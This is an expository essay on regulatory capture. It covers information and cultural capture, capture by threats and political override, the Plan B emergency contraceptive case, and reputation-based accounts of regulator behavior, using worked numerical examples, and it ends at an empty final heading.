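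Wallach objects that McCarty's results depend on the doubtful assumptions that anyone can learn the true effects of a regulation by spending enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second assumption seems to me the more serious problem, especially in finance, where many banks lost heavily on mortgage securities they had created themselves. Deferring to a company is a good policy only if the company really knows more than the agency. Suppose the gas company also typically misjudges its proposal by 2, and years of normal operation don't reveal the mistake. In the third row, an agency that trusted the company would accept a proposal with an average loss of 13 (9 plus 4), while its own guess would have an average loss of only 9.

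Complexity also doesn't always give the industry the advantage. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a field in which the information that regulation produces outweighs that advantage. This is probably because a company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works, so the agency can refuse approval without knowing more than the company does.

This account and Laffont and Tirole's can predict the same industry-friendly decisions but imply opposite reforms. Moss and Carpenter cite an argument by Laffont and Martimort that dividing information among several regulators makes collusion more expensive, because no single regulator has enough to sell. If the problem is a lack of expertise, dividing the information could make that problem worse, since each regulator would understand less and depend more on the industry.

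### Too much to read

A company can also gain influence by supplying more information than an agency can handle. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this *information capture*. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) explains that it exploits American administrative law, which requires agencies to consider every submission. Interest groups can therefore flood an agency with complex material, and officials who cannot process it all resort to shortcuts that may mislead them.

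Suppose an agency's staff can check 10,000 pages before a deadline. If a gas company submits 2,000 pages and a residents' group submits 200, the staff can check everything. But the company can gain an advantage by submitting 40,000 pages, without hiding or faking anything. The staff can then check only about a quarter of them and will probably rely on the company's own summary for the rest. The residents would have to read the same 40,000 pages to rebut them, and may give up.

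Companies have more contact with agencies than advocacy groups do. In early 2011, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission was writing new rules for derivatives after the financial crisis. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, said it had held 475 meetings in the previous five months, probably more than 90 percent of them with large institutions or corporations. A coalition of hundreds of progressive organizations had campaigned for the law and was still active but could not match that number of meetings. Kwak treats this as an advantage for industry. However, the *New York Times* article that reported the figure called Gensler a "gung-ho regulator" in its headline, so frequent meetings with industry don't necessarily make an official lenient.

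Sending many comments doesn't guarantee success either. In 2003, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks, proposed two rules that would exempt those banks from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters. Leaving aside form letters, the vast majority opposed the rules, and the only category of respondents without a majority against them was within the banking industry. The OCC made some changes but kept the exemption. Wagner's argument concerns technical material that overwhelms the staff, so a large number of short letters doesn't refute it. But OCC officials understood the objections well enough and still sided with the banks, which suggests that they already shared the banks' view.

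### Identity, status and relationships

The OCC had taken a similar position in court. In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said were illegal in California, where she lived. During the lawsuit, the OCC proposed a regulation that defined late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its credit card business because of that state's favorable rules. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won.

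An official could have reached the OCC's position honestly, since a bank that can ignore fifty different sets of rules on fees may be able to offer cheaper credit. Kwak argues that financial regulators found arguments of this kind so persuasive because officials, like everyone else, are influenced by who is talking as well as by what they say. He calls this *cultural capture* and describes three channels for it.

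The first is identity. People favor members of their own group even when the group is trivial or random. In one experiment, participants gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to the argument about cheaper credit than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary people against large companies, even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

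Before Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect consumers in finance, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. Kwak describes a visit by members of the new bureau's start-up team to a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to a man he mistook for a member of the team. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," and explained that he worked for the company's existing regulator.

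Status is the second channel. In one study, experimenters named some participants "stars", supposedly for their performance in a trivia quiz but effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. People also copy those they admire, particularly when they cannot easily learn for themselves. Before the crisis, banking had money, glamour and mathematics, and in 2005 finance was attracting 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into jobs. Officials setting banks' capital requirements could keep an old rule that treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong, or adopt statistical models that they might not understand but that famous economists supported.

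The third channel is relationships. People care what others think of them, especially those they see often. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier worked faster when fast colleagues behind her could watch her, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. Similarly, an inspector who will see a bank's staff again next week may find it hard to embarrass them today. The finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman noticed this in himself after officials invited him to the Treasury in 2009. He left with more sympathy for them and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who attended a similar meeting, notes that cookies were the only material benefit.

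These channels can work separately. For example, an official may dislike bankers as a group but see one every morning at their children's school. The channels can also strengthen each other, and Kwak thinks they matter most when an issue is complex and the agency is short of staff, because officials who cannot assess an argument have to rely on their opinion of the person making it. Depending on industry for information therefore makes a shared outlook more influential.

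The experiments are good evidence that people behave this way, but most involved students or small sums, and none involved a regulator deciding a real case. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome. He argues that ignoring it would be worse, since the law would then protect agencies only from bribery. That is a reasonable argument for precautions, but it doesn't show how common cultural capture is.

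### What researchers have measured

*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review hosted by the London School of Economics, found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms in 39 relevant studies. It groups them under five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Kwak's channels of identity and relationships fit easily into this list. Ayres and Braithwaite's suggestion that regulators cooperate with firms because they want to avoid conflict at work seems to belong under avoidance.

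According to the review, the threat of capture in established democracies usually comes less from bribery and similar payments than from such social processes. But with so many descriptions and mechanisms in only 39 studies, combining their results into an estimate of the effect's size would be difficult. The review says the field still has theoretical and methodological problems to solve, and it proposes 33 behaviors that researchers could look for.

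Kwak defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behavior toward those of the companies they regulate, and push other views aside. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, this doesn't require the industry to have intended or done anything. An agency that recruits only former bankers because nobody else applies could meet Kwak's definition. Kwak thinks an industry can also bring about capture in the stricter sense this way, by deliberately cultivating its regulators' sympathy.

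Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure identification directly. They sent an anonymous survey to all staff who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. The survey asked, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, and whether they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector. It also asked how many years they had worked in finance (4.9 on average) and how their bosses would rate their work.

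Supervisors with more years in finance identified more strongly with the sector, and those who identified more strongly reported doing their jobs less well. Both effects were small. One standard deviation more industry experience went with 0.18 standard deviations more identification, and one standard deviation more identification went with about 0.18 standard deviations lower reported performance. Multiplying the two suggests that an extra standard deviation of industry experience lowered reported performance by only about 0.03 standard deviations through identification with the sector.

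The measure of performance is a greater weakness. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry were more lenient, but they measured whether supervisors completed their assigned duties, not how lenient they were with banks. A supervisor could do every assigned task and still believe whatever the banks said. Respondents also estimated their boss's opinion themselves, and these estimates correlated at only 0.17 with their last formal evaluation. Veltrop and de Haan had to rely on self-reports because the survey was anonymous, and they acknowledge that using one questionnaire for everything may have biased the results.

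Supervisors who had spent longer at the agencies identified with the financial sector no more or less than newer colleagues did. If regular contact with bankers gradually won supervisors over, identification should have risen with years of service. This result counts against the relationships channel, at least as a slow process, and suggests that supervisors bring their outlook from earlier jobs. However, a survey taken at one time cannot settle the matter, because the supervisors who came to identify most with banks may have left to work for them.

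Jeffrey Cohen's study of decisions at the US Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974 points in the same direction. According to Veltrop and de Haan, it found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported its interests more throughout their time in office. This doesn't show that the commissioners were wrong, because working in an industry also teaches people about it.

### When the shared belief may be true

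If a regulator agrees with a company because the company has the better argument, the agency has learned something and the public benefits. Counting every such agreement as capture would mean faulting regulators for listening to good arguments. Reiss (2012) argues that close relationships with industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that critics should work out when such relationships are good or bad instead of name-calling.

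Kwak grants that bank regulators before the crisis may have been persuaded that free financial markets served the public. He also grants that a bad outcome doesn't prove a policy was bad, just as a football team that fails to gain a yard on fourth down may still have been right to try. But he doubts that the crisis was just bad luck, and he asks why the regulators' mistakes favored the industry.

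In principle, the direction of an agency's mistakes is a useful test. An agency that is only learning should be too strict about as often as it is too lenient. If it made 20 independent mistakes, each equally likely to help or hurt the industry, 15 or more would help the industry only about 2 percent of the time. But the decisions before 2007 were not independent. Several agencies loosened their rules because of the same theory about efficient markets, so if that theory was wrong, their errors should count as closer to one mistake than to twenty. Lenient mistakes are also easier to see, because a bank collapse makes the news, while hardly anyone notices a useful product that a strict rule kept off the market.

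A better test would keep the argument the same and change only its stated author. Researchers could give supervisors an identical memo about a proposed rule and tell half of them, chosen at random, that a bank wrote it and the other half that a consumer group did. If supervisors judge the argument on its merits, the name should matter only as far as one author is more reliable than the other. Researchers could repeat the test with a claim that anyone could check, for which the author's reliability should hardly matter. Kwak thinks experiments are unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. He is probably right about real decisions, but Dutch supervisors were willing to answer a long questionnaire about their loyalties, so such an experiment seems feasible.

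Researchers could also look at how an agency's beliefs change. An official who has learned from a bank should become more confident when the bank's predictions succeed and less confident when they fail. Researchers could also study agencies that assign similar cases to staff at random. If former bankers judge those cases more leniently than their colleagues do, the outcomes a few years later may show which group was right. Comparing the agency with outside experts is of limited help, since business may influence them too. In a chapter that Moss and Carpenter discuss, the economist Luigi Zingales argues that business interests influence academic economists, partly because economists want data and positions that companies can offer.

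Some regulators' conduct is hard to explain as honest agreement with the industry. Kwak reports that one bank regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let IndyMac Bancorp backdate an injection of capital so that it would look healthier and escape further restrictions. A sincere belief that markets work well does not explain why an official would accept a false date.

To distinguish belief from a side contract, researchers would need to know how officials behave when they have nothing to gain. If a new law barred officials from taking jobs at the company, an engineer who was hoping for one should become stricter, while one who honestly trusts the company should carry on as before. The trusting engineer's private notes should also contain the same arguments as his public reports.

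### Remedies for an honest regulator

This is also why restrictions on later employment do little against honest agreement. A *cooling-off period* makes officials wait, often for a year or two, before they can work for a company they regulated. The wait reduces the value of a future job but doesn't change what officials honestly believe. Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that a waiting period would help against identification with the industry that comes from having worked in it, because in their survey this identification didn't fade during supervisors' years at the agency. For the same reason, they see no support for moving staff around regularly.

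Higher pay has the same limitation. It may make a bribe less tempting, but it doesn't help an official notice a problem she has missed. A modest raise would also hardly reduce the status of bankers who earn several times her salary. Higher pay can help indirectly if it lets an agency hire people who understand the industry well enough to question it.

The most direct way for an agency to depend less on industry information is to build its own expertise. Moss and Carpenter report that McCarty wants agencies in complex fields to develop training and careers that are more independent of the industry. They also describe a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found three American public health agencies more independent of their industries than the bureau that regulates gun dealers, and who attributes this partly to the health agencies' scientific expertise. Wallach complains that Cuéllar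 treats it as obvious that one of these agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, was right to try to regulate tobacco under its existing powers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that expertise helps an agency resist an industry than that it helps the agency reach the right decision.

Kwak suggests countering the shared outlook by drawing regulators from a wider range of backgrounds. About half of the supervisors at the Dutch agencies came from the financial industry, and an agency that refused to hire such people would lose much of the knowledge it needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who care about the environment, illustrates the benefit and the risk of wider recruitment. Observers often cite it as an agency that industry has not captured, but some critics say that environmental groups have captured it.

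Veltrop and de Haan favor strengthening supervisors' professional identity through training and professional associations. In their survey, identification with the financial sector was associated with worse reported performance among people who did not identify strongly as supervisors, but the association almost disappeared among those who did. This is encouraging, but people who identify strongly as supervisors may differ in other ways, and nobody has shown that training would produce the same effect. Veltrop and de Haan also cite William Berry's 1979 study of American utility regulation, which found that commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment were less susceptible to capture.

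The last approach is to make sure somebody argues against the industry's view. Kwak recommends independent "devil's advocates" within agencies, as well as academic advisory boards that review an agency's data and methods. Academics may share the industry's outlook, as Zingales warns, so a board should include people who disagree with one another. Moss and Carpenter add state and local officials, whose comments on proposed federal rules can counterbalance those of businesses. These critics can help only if they have the time and skill to understand the evidence. If the gas company submits 40,000 pages, a devil's advocate who can read only 10,000 will also have to trust the company's summary.

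## Capture by threat and political override

An engineer who has checked the company's figures himself and wants no job there may still write "inconclusive" because he fears what the company could do to him. The economist Rafael Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known several people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. They worried about the consequences for themselves and their families, and political parties often left their reformers to face the attacks alone. If threats matter, hiring honest officials is not enough to prevent capture.

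### Silver or lead

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella 2003) models honest, able politicians who want to be reelected. The desire for reelection leads them to choose good policies in all circumstances if nobody can harass them, but only in some circumstances if an interest group can.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) lets the group offer rewards as well as make threats. The title, "silver or lead?", refers to the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials between taking a bribe and being killed. Milder threats include lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press.

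Let h be what it would cost an official to make the wrong decision, counting his conscience and the risk of getting caught. The group offers him a reward b if he gives way and threatens him with an expected punishment p if he refuses. He gives way if

b + p ≥ h

so the group needs to offer only h − p. Suppose that h is $100,000 for the engineer who has found proof of good pipes. The table uses invented figures, and the expected punishment is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens.

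| Threat | Harm to the engineer | Chance if he refuses | Expected punishment | Reward still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | $100,000 |
| Lawsuit | $80,000 | 50% | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Smear campaign | $150,000 | 20% | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Cut to the agency's budget | $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Dismissal | $200,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Lawsuit and dismissal | $280,000 | as above | $100,000 | 0 |

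A budget cut hardly frightens the engineer, because it mostly harms the agency, but it may frighten the agency's head. In the last row of the table, the company gets the silence it wants without paying him.

Threats can be worthwhile even if punishing people is expensive, because the company has to punish only those who refuse. Suppose it costs the company $240,000 in legal fees to do an engineer $80,000 of harm, and every dollar of reward costs it $1.50, as before. Four engineers in five will stay silent if the terms are good enough, and the fifth always refuses. With rewards alone, the company would spend $150,000 on each of the four, or $600,000 in total. If it also threatens all five with $80,000 of harm, it spends $30,000 on each of the four and $240,000 on suing the fifth, or $360,000 in total. The average cost of each silence falls from $150,000 to $90,000, so pressure becomes worthwhile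 even for a company with only $100,000 at stake in each case. Dal Bó and colleagues prove more generally that when threats are available, more groups find pressure worthwhile and the bribes they offer are smaller. They suggest this may help explain why interest groups in the United States spend so little on politics compared with what they can gain.

Unlike a bribe, a threat can also exceed the company's stake, because the company pays nothing when the threat works. This makes Laffont and Tirole's remedy more expensive. In the earlier example, a reward of $7.4 million for proof of good pipes was enough to outbid the company. If the company could also threaten the agency's staff with $2 million of harm, the legislature would have to pay them $9.4 million, and would probably do better to cover their legal costs.

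The weakest assumption is that officials believe the threat. Once the engineer has reported the pipes, suing him gains the company nothing this year. It would sue only to frighten other engineers later, so its threat is most believable if it expects to deal with the agency for decades.

Successful threats leave very little evidence. In June 2002 the guerrilla group FARC told 463 Colombian mayors to resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. When a company makes milder threats against a regulator, a researcher might find neither a payment nor a punishment. A year without lawsuits could mean either that the company never threatens anyone or that its threats always work. It therefore makes sense to start with the officials who refused, since they are the ones the company has a reason to punish.

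### Who still wants the job

In the 2006 model, the engineer who gives in ends up no better off than the one who refuses, because the reward and the threat together only just outweigh h. Either way, the job is worth his salary minus p. If it pays $120,000 a year and the threatened harm is equivalent to $20,000 a year, people who could earn more than $100,000 elsewhere won't apply. Dal Bó and colleagues measure ability by what a person could earn in the private sector, so they conclude that threats lower the quality of officials. Bribes alone would not have this effect. Giving officials control of more money can also lower their quality, because it attracts groups that would otherwise leave them alone, although Dal Bó and colleagues accept that able people may like having more discretion.

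Some evidence from electoral politics fits this prediction. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Economic Retaliation and the Decline of Opposition Quality* describes Folsz's research on countries where democracy is declining. She argues that the threat of economic retaliation keeps talented people from running for the opposition. However, this threat comes from the government, not from a regulated industry.

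Dal Bó and Di Tella propose making pressure harder to exert and office more rewarding, so that a politician has more to lose by disappointing voters. They add that voters may be wise to ignore bad press about a politician's private life, since a smear that changes no votes is a weak threat.

However, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement but also faced more criminal violence. This fits the idea that a group turns to threats when officials become harder to buy. But the improvement came from changes in how politicians behaved in office, not from better candidates, so it doesn't support the prediction about quality.

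Legal immunity protects honest officials from false charges, but it also protects corrupt ones from true charges. Dal Bó and colleagues use θ for both the share of bribed officials the courts catch and the share of false charges the courts throw out. Suppose an official earns $100,000. Taking a bribe would trouble his conscience as much as losing $40,000, and a false charge would do him $40,000 of harm if the courts accepted it. If the courts catch him taking a bribe, he loses both his salary and the bribe. The table shows the smallest bribe that would persuade him.

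| Courts | No immunity | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 10%) | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Good (θ = 60%) | $210,000 | $40,000 |

Immunity makes this official harder to bribe if the courts are weak and much easier to bribe if they are good. In 2002, during Argentina's financial crisis, the new head of the central bank, Mario Blejer, asked for immunity for its leaders. Banks found it easy to sue their regulators, and he was having trouble attracting distinguished people to the board. Congress refused and he resigned. The model implies that his request was reasonable in Argentina, but that granting the same immunity might increase corruption in a country with good courts.

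### A legislature with aims of its own

A company can sue or smear an official by itself, but it needs a politician's help to cut his budget or dismiss him. The model of the gas network ruled this out by assuming that the legislature wants only what is good for the public. *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* calls this way of modeling capture naive. It argues that agencies are generally eager to please the congressional committees that oversee them and set their budgets, and that the problem lies in the committees themselves.

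*Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators* (Spiller, 1990) treats the regulator as the agent of several principals, Congress and the interest groups, who all try to influence him but want different things. The subtitle, "Let Them Be Bribed", suggests that Congress may be content to let an industry reward its regulators.

A legislature might let regulators take later jobs in the industry they regulate because it can then pay them less. Suppose an engineer will work for the agency only if the career is worth $120,000 a year to him, and he values the prospect of a later job at the gas company at $30,000 a year. The legislature can then hire him for $90,000. A legislature that cared only about the public would weigh this saving against the higher gas bills that result. One that also relies on the company for campaign money has less reason to object to the higher bills.

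Companies can also help legislators put pressure on an agency. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, argue that interest groups both warn legislators about an agency's plans and subsidize the work of sympathetic legislators, who then intervene. Hall and Miler tested this by surveying lobbyists in person about an air quality rule. A legislator who already agrees with the company doesn't need a bribe, but he may need somebody to read the technical documents and draft his letter to the agency.

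Legislators can settle much of this in advance. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, argue that the coalition behind a law uses procedure to keep the agency on its side after the coalition breaks up. Notice-and-comment rules let the coalition's supporters know before the agency acts, and the burden of proof decides who wins when the evidence is unclear. For example, drug companies bear this burden for new drugs, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, so inconclusive evidence left the chemical on the market. Economists call this use of procedure *deck-stacking*. An industry that helped write the procedures may get the decisions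 it wants without having to influence inspectors.

Deck-stacking doesn't always work. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, handled comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The agency responded more to doctors who expected the reform to lower their fees than to those it was supposed to benefit. The conclusion applies only to this kind of procedure, since Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

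Legislators' control over agencies is hard to measure for the same reason that threats are hard to detect. An article on the Federal Trade Commission from the Cato Institute compares Congress's powers to a "club behind the door": the better the club works, the less often Congress uses it. The rarity of serious congressional hearings could mean that agencies had already done what the committees wanted. It could equally mean that agencies were independent, as some scholars had inferred.

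### The health secretary and the emergency contraceptive

Overrides are easiest to study when both sides put their reasons in writing, as they did in a dispute over emergency contraception. Plan B One-Step is a single pill that reduces the chance of pregnancy if taken soon after sex. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed pharmacies to sell it without a prescription to customers aged 17 and over. In February 2011 its maker, Teva, asked the agency to remove the prescription requirement for younger customers too, and submitted studies of whether adolescents could understand the label and use the pill correctly without a doctor.

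The FDA's drug reviewers concluded that girls under 17 could safely use Plan B One-Step, Teva's emergency contraceptive pill, without a prescription, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. On December 7, 2011, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to reject Teva's application. Sebelius wrote that about 10 percent of girls can bear children by the age of 11.1, that the youngest girls think and behave differently from older adolescents, and that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which girls could buy the pill. Hamburg said in a statement the same day that the scientific evidence supported approval and that the secretary had overruled her. President Obama, who was preparing to run for reelection, said he had not taken part in the decision but supported it as the father of two daughters.

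Campaigners and several women were already suing the FDA over its refusal to lift the restrictions. The judge, Edward Korman, had ruled in 2009 that political pressure distorted the agency's earlier decisions on Plan B under President Bush. In April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, he found that the new refusal was arbitrary, capricious and unreasonable, and that Sebelius had acted for political reasons. He thought very few 11-year-olds would use the pill, and pointed out that the FDA lets children of any age buy more dangerous medicines without demanding such studies. He gave the agency 30 days to make this type of emergency contraceptive available without a prescription or an age limit. The administration dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA then approved Plan B One-Step for all ages.

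This political override is a poor example of capture. The regulated company wanted approval and lost. Groups that opposed easier access to contraception got what they wanted, but Korman's finding of a political motive doesn't show that any of them brought the decision about, since a president's advisers can worry about an election without being lobbied. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a link to an organized group's own action, which is missing here.

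### When politicians should overrule experts

There is a reasonable case for letting Sebelius decide. The FDA's reviewers can find out whether a 12-year-old understands a label, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how much say her parents should have. Voters can remove a president who gets this wrong, but not a drug reviewer. A second article from the Cato Institute describes the view that agencies exist to reconcile the demands of competing groups. On that view, an agency that decides on purely technical grounds seems to be ignoring those groups. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) likewise includes voters' preferences among its standards for judging agencies' rules.

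Sebelius gave a different reason, however. She said that the data were incomplete, which was a claim about evidence the FDA's reviewers had already examined. If she wanted parents to have a say, she could have asked Congress to change the law. Stated reasons are therefore the first thing to check. An elected official who accepts the experts' finding and explains why other values outweigh it is doing her job. If she disputes the finding, she should have evidence that the experts lacked or misread.

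Who benefits also matters, although people can gain from a decision they did nothing to obtain. In 1987, five US senators met federal regulators who were investigating Lincoln Savings and Loan. Its owner, Charles Keating, had raised large sums for the senators' campaigns and causes and had asked for their help. Lincoln failed two years later and cost taxpayers more than $2 billion. Keating's fundraising and request for help, together with the benefit to a single company, make the case for capture much stronger than it is for Plan B.

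The most useful safeguard is to publish the technical finding before politicians decide. Hamburg's statement told everyone what the FDA had concluded, so Korman could compare Sebelius's reasons with the agency's own. If Sebelius had privately persuaded the reviewers to call the data inconclusive, he would have seen an agency and a secretary in agreement, and American judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions. Publication leaves elected officials free to overrule experts but makes it hard for them to pretend that the experts agreed. (The same tests apply to changes in the leadership and publications of the US center.)

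Politicians have reasons to resist such a rule. Miller and Whitford argue that politicians cannot commit to leaving agencies alone, even when everyone would gain if they did. An official who can lose her job for publishing a finding also faces the engineer's inequality, with dismissal as the punishment. A legal duty to publish protects her better than a right to publish, because a minister who dislikes the finding cannot blame her for releasing it.

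## The rival account: reputation and the avoidance of blame

Officials who want to protect their reputations may make the same decisions as captured officials. An engineer who is only fairly sure that the pipes are good has a reason to write "inconclusive" even if nobody has offered him a job or threatened to sue. If he reports that they are good and is wrong, the company will publicize his error, whereas nobody is likely to find out what he missed if he writes "inconclusive."

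### Why a careful agency makes companies wait

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, asked whether large companies would still do better under an agency that no company had influenced. His main example is the FDA's approval of new drugs. In his model, the agency guards its reputation for protecting the public, which helps it win legal powers, fend off political attacks and recruit good staff. A dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a recall doesn't restore it, because the recall itself shows that the agency made a mistake. Carpenter therefore treats approval as irreversible. (His 2010 book on the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, is also about the agency's reputation.)

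Delay has a political cost too, since patients and companies press for new drugs. Let A be what the agency gains from approving a drug, μ the harm the drug does each year, and r the rate at which the agency discounts the future. An agency that knew μ would approve the drug if μ were below rA. In fact it has to estimate μ from trials whose results are partly luck, so it approves only when its estimate falls to

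rA − (the value of what it could still learn by waiting)

The second term shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the agency becomes easier to satisfy the longer it has studied a drug. This happens even if the agency doesn't dislike risk, because waiting is valuable when it can still refuse a drug that turns out badly.

This gives an advantage to companies the agency already knows. Suppose, in a much simpler case than Carpenter's, that the agency's net benefit from approving a drug is 10 minus the harm the drug does. The harm has two equally likely levels, and another year of trials would reveal the true one. A benefit next year is worth 90 percent of the same benefit today.

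| Company | Possible harm | Gain from approving now | Gain from waiting a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2 or 14 | 2 | 3.6 | Wait |
| Well known, average record | 7 or 9 | 2 | 1.8 | Approve |
| Well known, slightly worse record | 8 or 9 | 1.5 | 1.35 | Approve |

The agency expects the same harm from the first two companies, but it waits for more evidence from the unknown one because the evidence might change its mind. Even the company with a slightly worse record gets its drug approved sooner than the newcomer. Carpenter proves that this can happen in his full model too, as long as the record isn't too bad and the approval comes early enough in the review. Large companies submit more drugs, so agencies know them better. Large companies can also survive a long review that might bankrupt a start-up.

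### Why the first drug gets through faster

Large companies have a second advantage if they are usually the first to treat a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients put pressure on the agency mainly when they have no treatment at all. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40 percent of those still ill. The first drug cures 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. The agency has the most to gain from approving the first, and the largest drop comes between the first and the second. A second drug that cured 60 percent would still help only 36,000 people, so the agency would have less reason to hurry even though the drug was better. (This leaves out other drugs that the agency expects to arrive soon, which reduce the value of approving the present one.)

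The behavior of AIDS patients supports the assumption about pressure. While the FDA was reviewing the drug ddI, protesters swamped its headquarters, and the agency approved the drug quickly. Patients angry about the price of AZT, an earlier drug, instead chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

Carpenter also cites Mary Olson's study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications got faster approvals. This pattern fits Stigler's theory of capture, but an agency with no favorites would also produce it. To distinguish the two explanations, Carpenter proposes controlling for how many drugs a company has submitted before. If familiarity explains the advantage, the effect of company size should then shrink, perhaps to nothing.

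That test would distinguish the reputation account from Stigler's theory, in which size matters because it brings political strength. It would work poorly for Martimort's theory, which depends on repeated dealings. The number of past submissions measures both the agency's knowledge of a company and how many chances the two have had to trade favors. A company's safety record is more useful, since it should matter a great deal to an agency worried about its reputation and much less to one the company is rewarding.

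### Keeping the company quiet

Carpenter's agency is strict because it fears approving a bad product, but Leaver explains how a similar fear can make a regulator too lenient. Her regulator wants to make good decisions, but also wants future employers or fellow professionals to think she is capable. She must decide whether to order a review that could lower an electric company's prices. She should order one if the company's costs have fallen. The company knows whether they have, and her own study of the costs is more often right if she is capable.

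The company announces that it will publicize any review that turns out to be a mistake, and will stay silent if she leaves its prices alone. Suppose half of regulators are able, able regulators are right 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent, and everyone expects regulators to follow their own studies. A correct review raises observers' estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 to 60 percent, and a mistaken one lowers it to 20 percent. The table shows the average estimate she can expect when her study indicates that costs have fallen.

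| Regulator | Orders a review | Does nothing, and nobody checks | Does nothing, and the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 56% | 50% | 24% |
| Less able | 44% | 50% | 36% |

An able regulator welcomes the chance to prove herself, but a less able one protects her reputation by doing nothing, even though a review is probably the right decision. With these figures, the less able regulator starts to ignore some of her findings if she cares more than about 3.3 times as much about her reputation as about getting the decision right. She cannot ignore all of them, because then only able regulators would order reviews, and ordering one would make her look able. Leaver calls decisions that keep interest groups quiet in this way *minimal squawk* behavior.

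The bias in this example is fairly small. A less able regulator still orders a review in at least 87 percent of the cases where her study supports one, however much she cares about her reputation. The bias is larger if able regulators are almost always right and the others are close to guessing. The model therefore shows that fear of criticism can bias regulators toward the industry without any payment, but not that it must do so often.

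### What longer terms did to electricity bills

Leaver compares this account with capture by looking at the length of state utility commissioners' terms. She argues that commissioners with long terms care less about impressing their next employer, so they should order more reviews when costs fall. If companies instead buy leniency through long relationships, these commissioners should order fewer.

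Leaver followed 99 electric companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990 and recorded whether each faced a new price review in a given year. She controlled for features of the company, the commission and the state, and for whether the company had been reviewed the year before. In her 2007 working paper, lengthening commissioners' terms from five years to six raised the estimated probability of a review by 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for companies whose operating costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. In her 2009 article, she also found that longer terms were associated with more reviews and lower household bills.

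The working paper puts the price difference at about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of term, or $20 a year for an average household. The $20 is probably too high, because it assumes that a household uses 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. A home that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would save only about $7.

Five of the states changed the length of the term during the period, mostly by shortening it. Pennsylvania, for example, cut it from ten years to five in 1986. In these five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990, while it fell from 57 to 25 percent in states that kept long terms. This comparison is only weakly significant and depends on few states. The timing of the decline helps to rule out the alternative explanation that commissioners with longer terms order more reviews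 because they have more experience. If experience were the cause, reviews should have declined gradually after a state shortened the term. Leaver looked at 11 states that shortened the term at various times from 1976 on and found an immediate drop.

A more basic problem is that her data don't consistently record whether the company or the commission requested a review. Companies usually request reviews to raise their prices, so the lower bills suggest that most of the additional reviews weren't requested for that reason.

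These results don't rule out other forms of capture. A commissioner with a short term will also need a new job sooner, and the regulated company might offer her one. George Hilton, the economist who coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972, thought commissioners pacified companies in the hope of working for them. Leaver sets this motive aside because laws had largely closed off such jobs. Where they had not, Hilton's version of capture would predict the same effect of longer terms as hers. She also accepts that her data can't rule out the possibility that regulators are open to bribes but companies find criticism more effective.

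### Silence as a way to avoid blame

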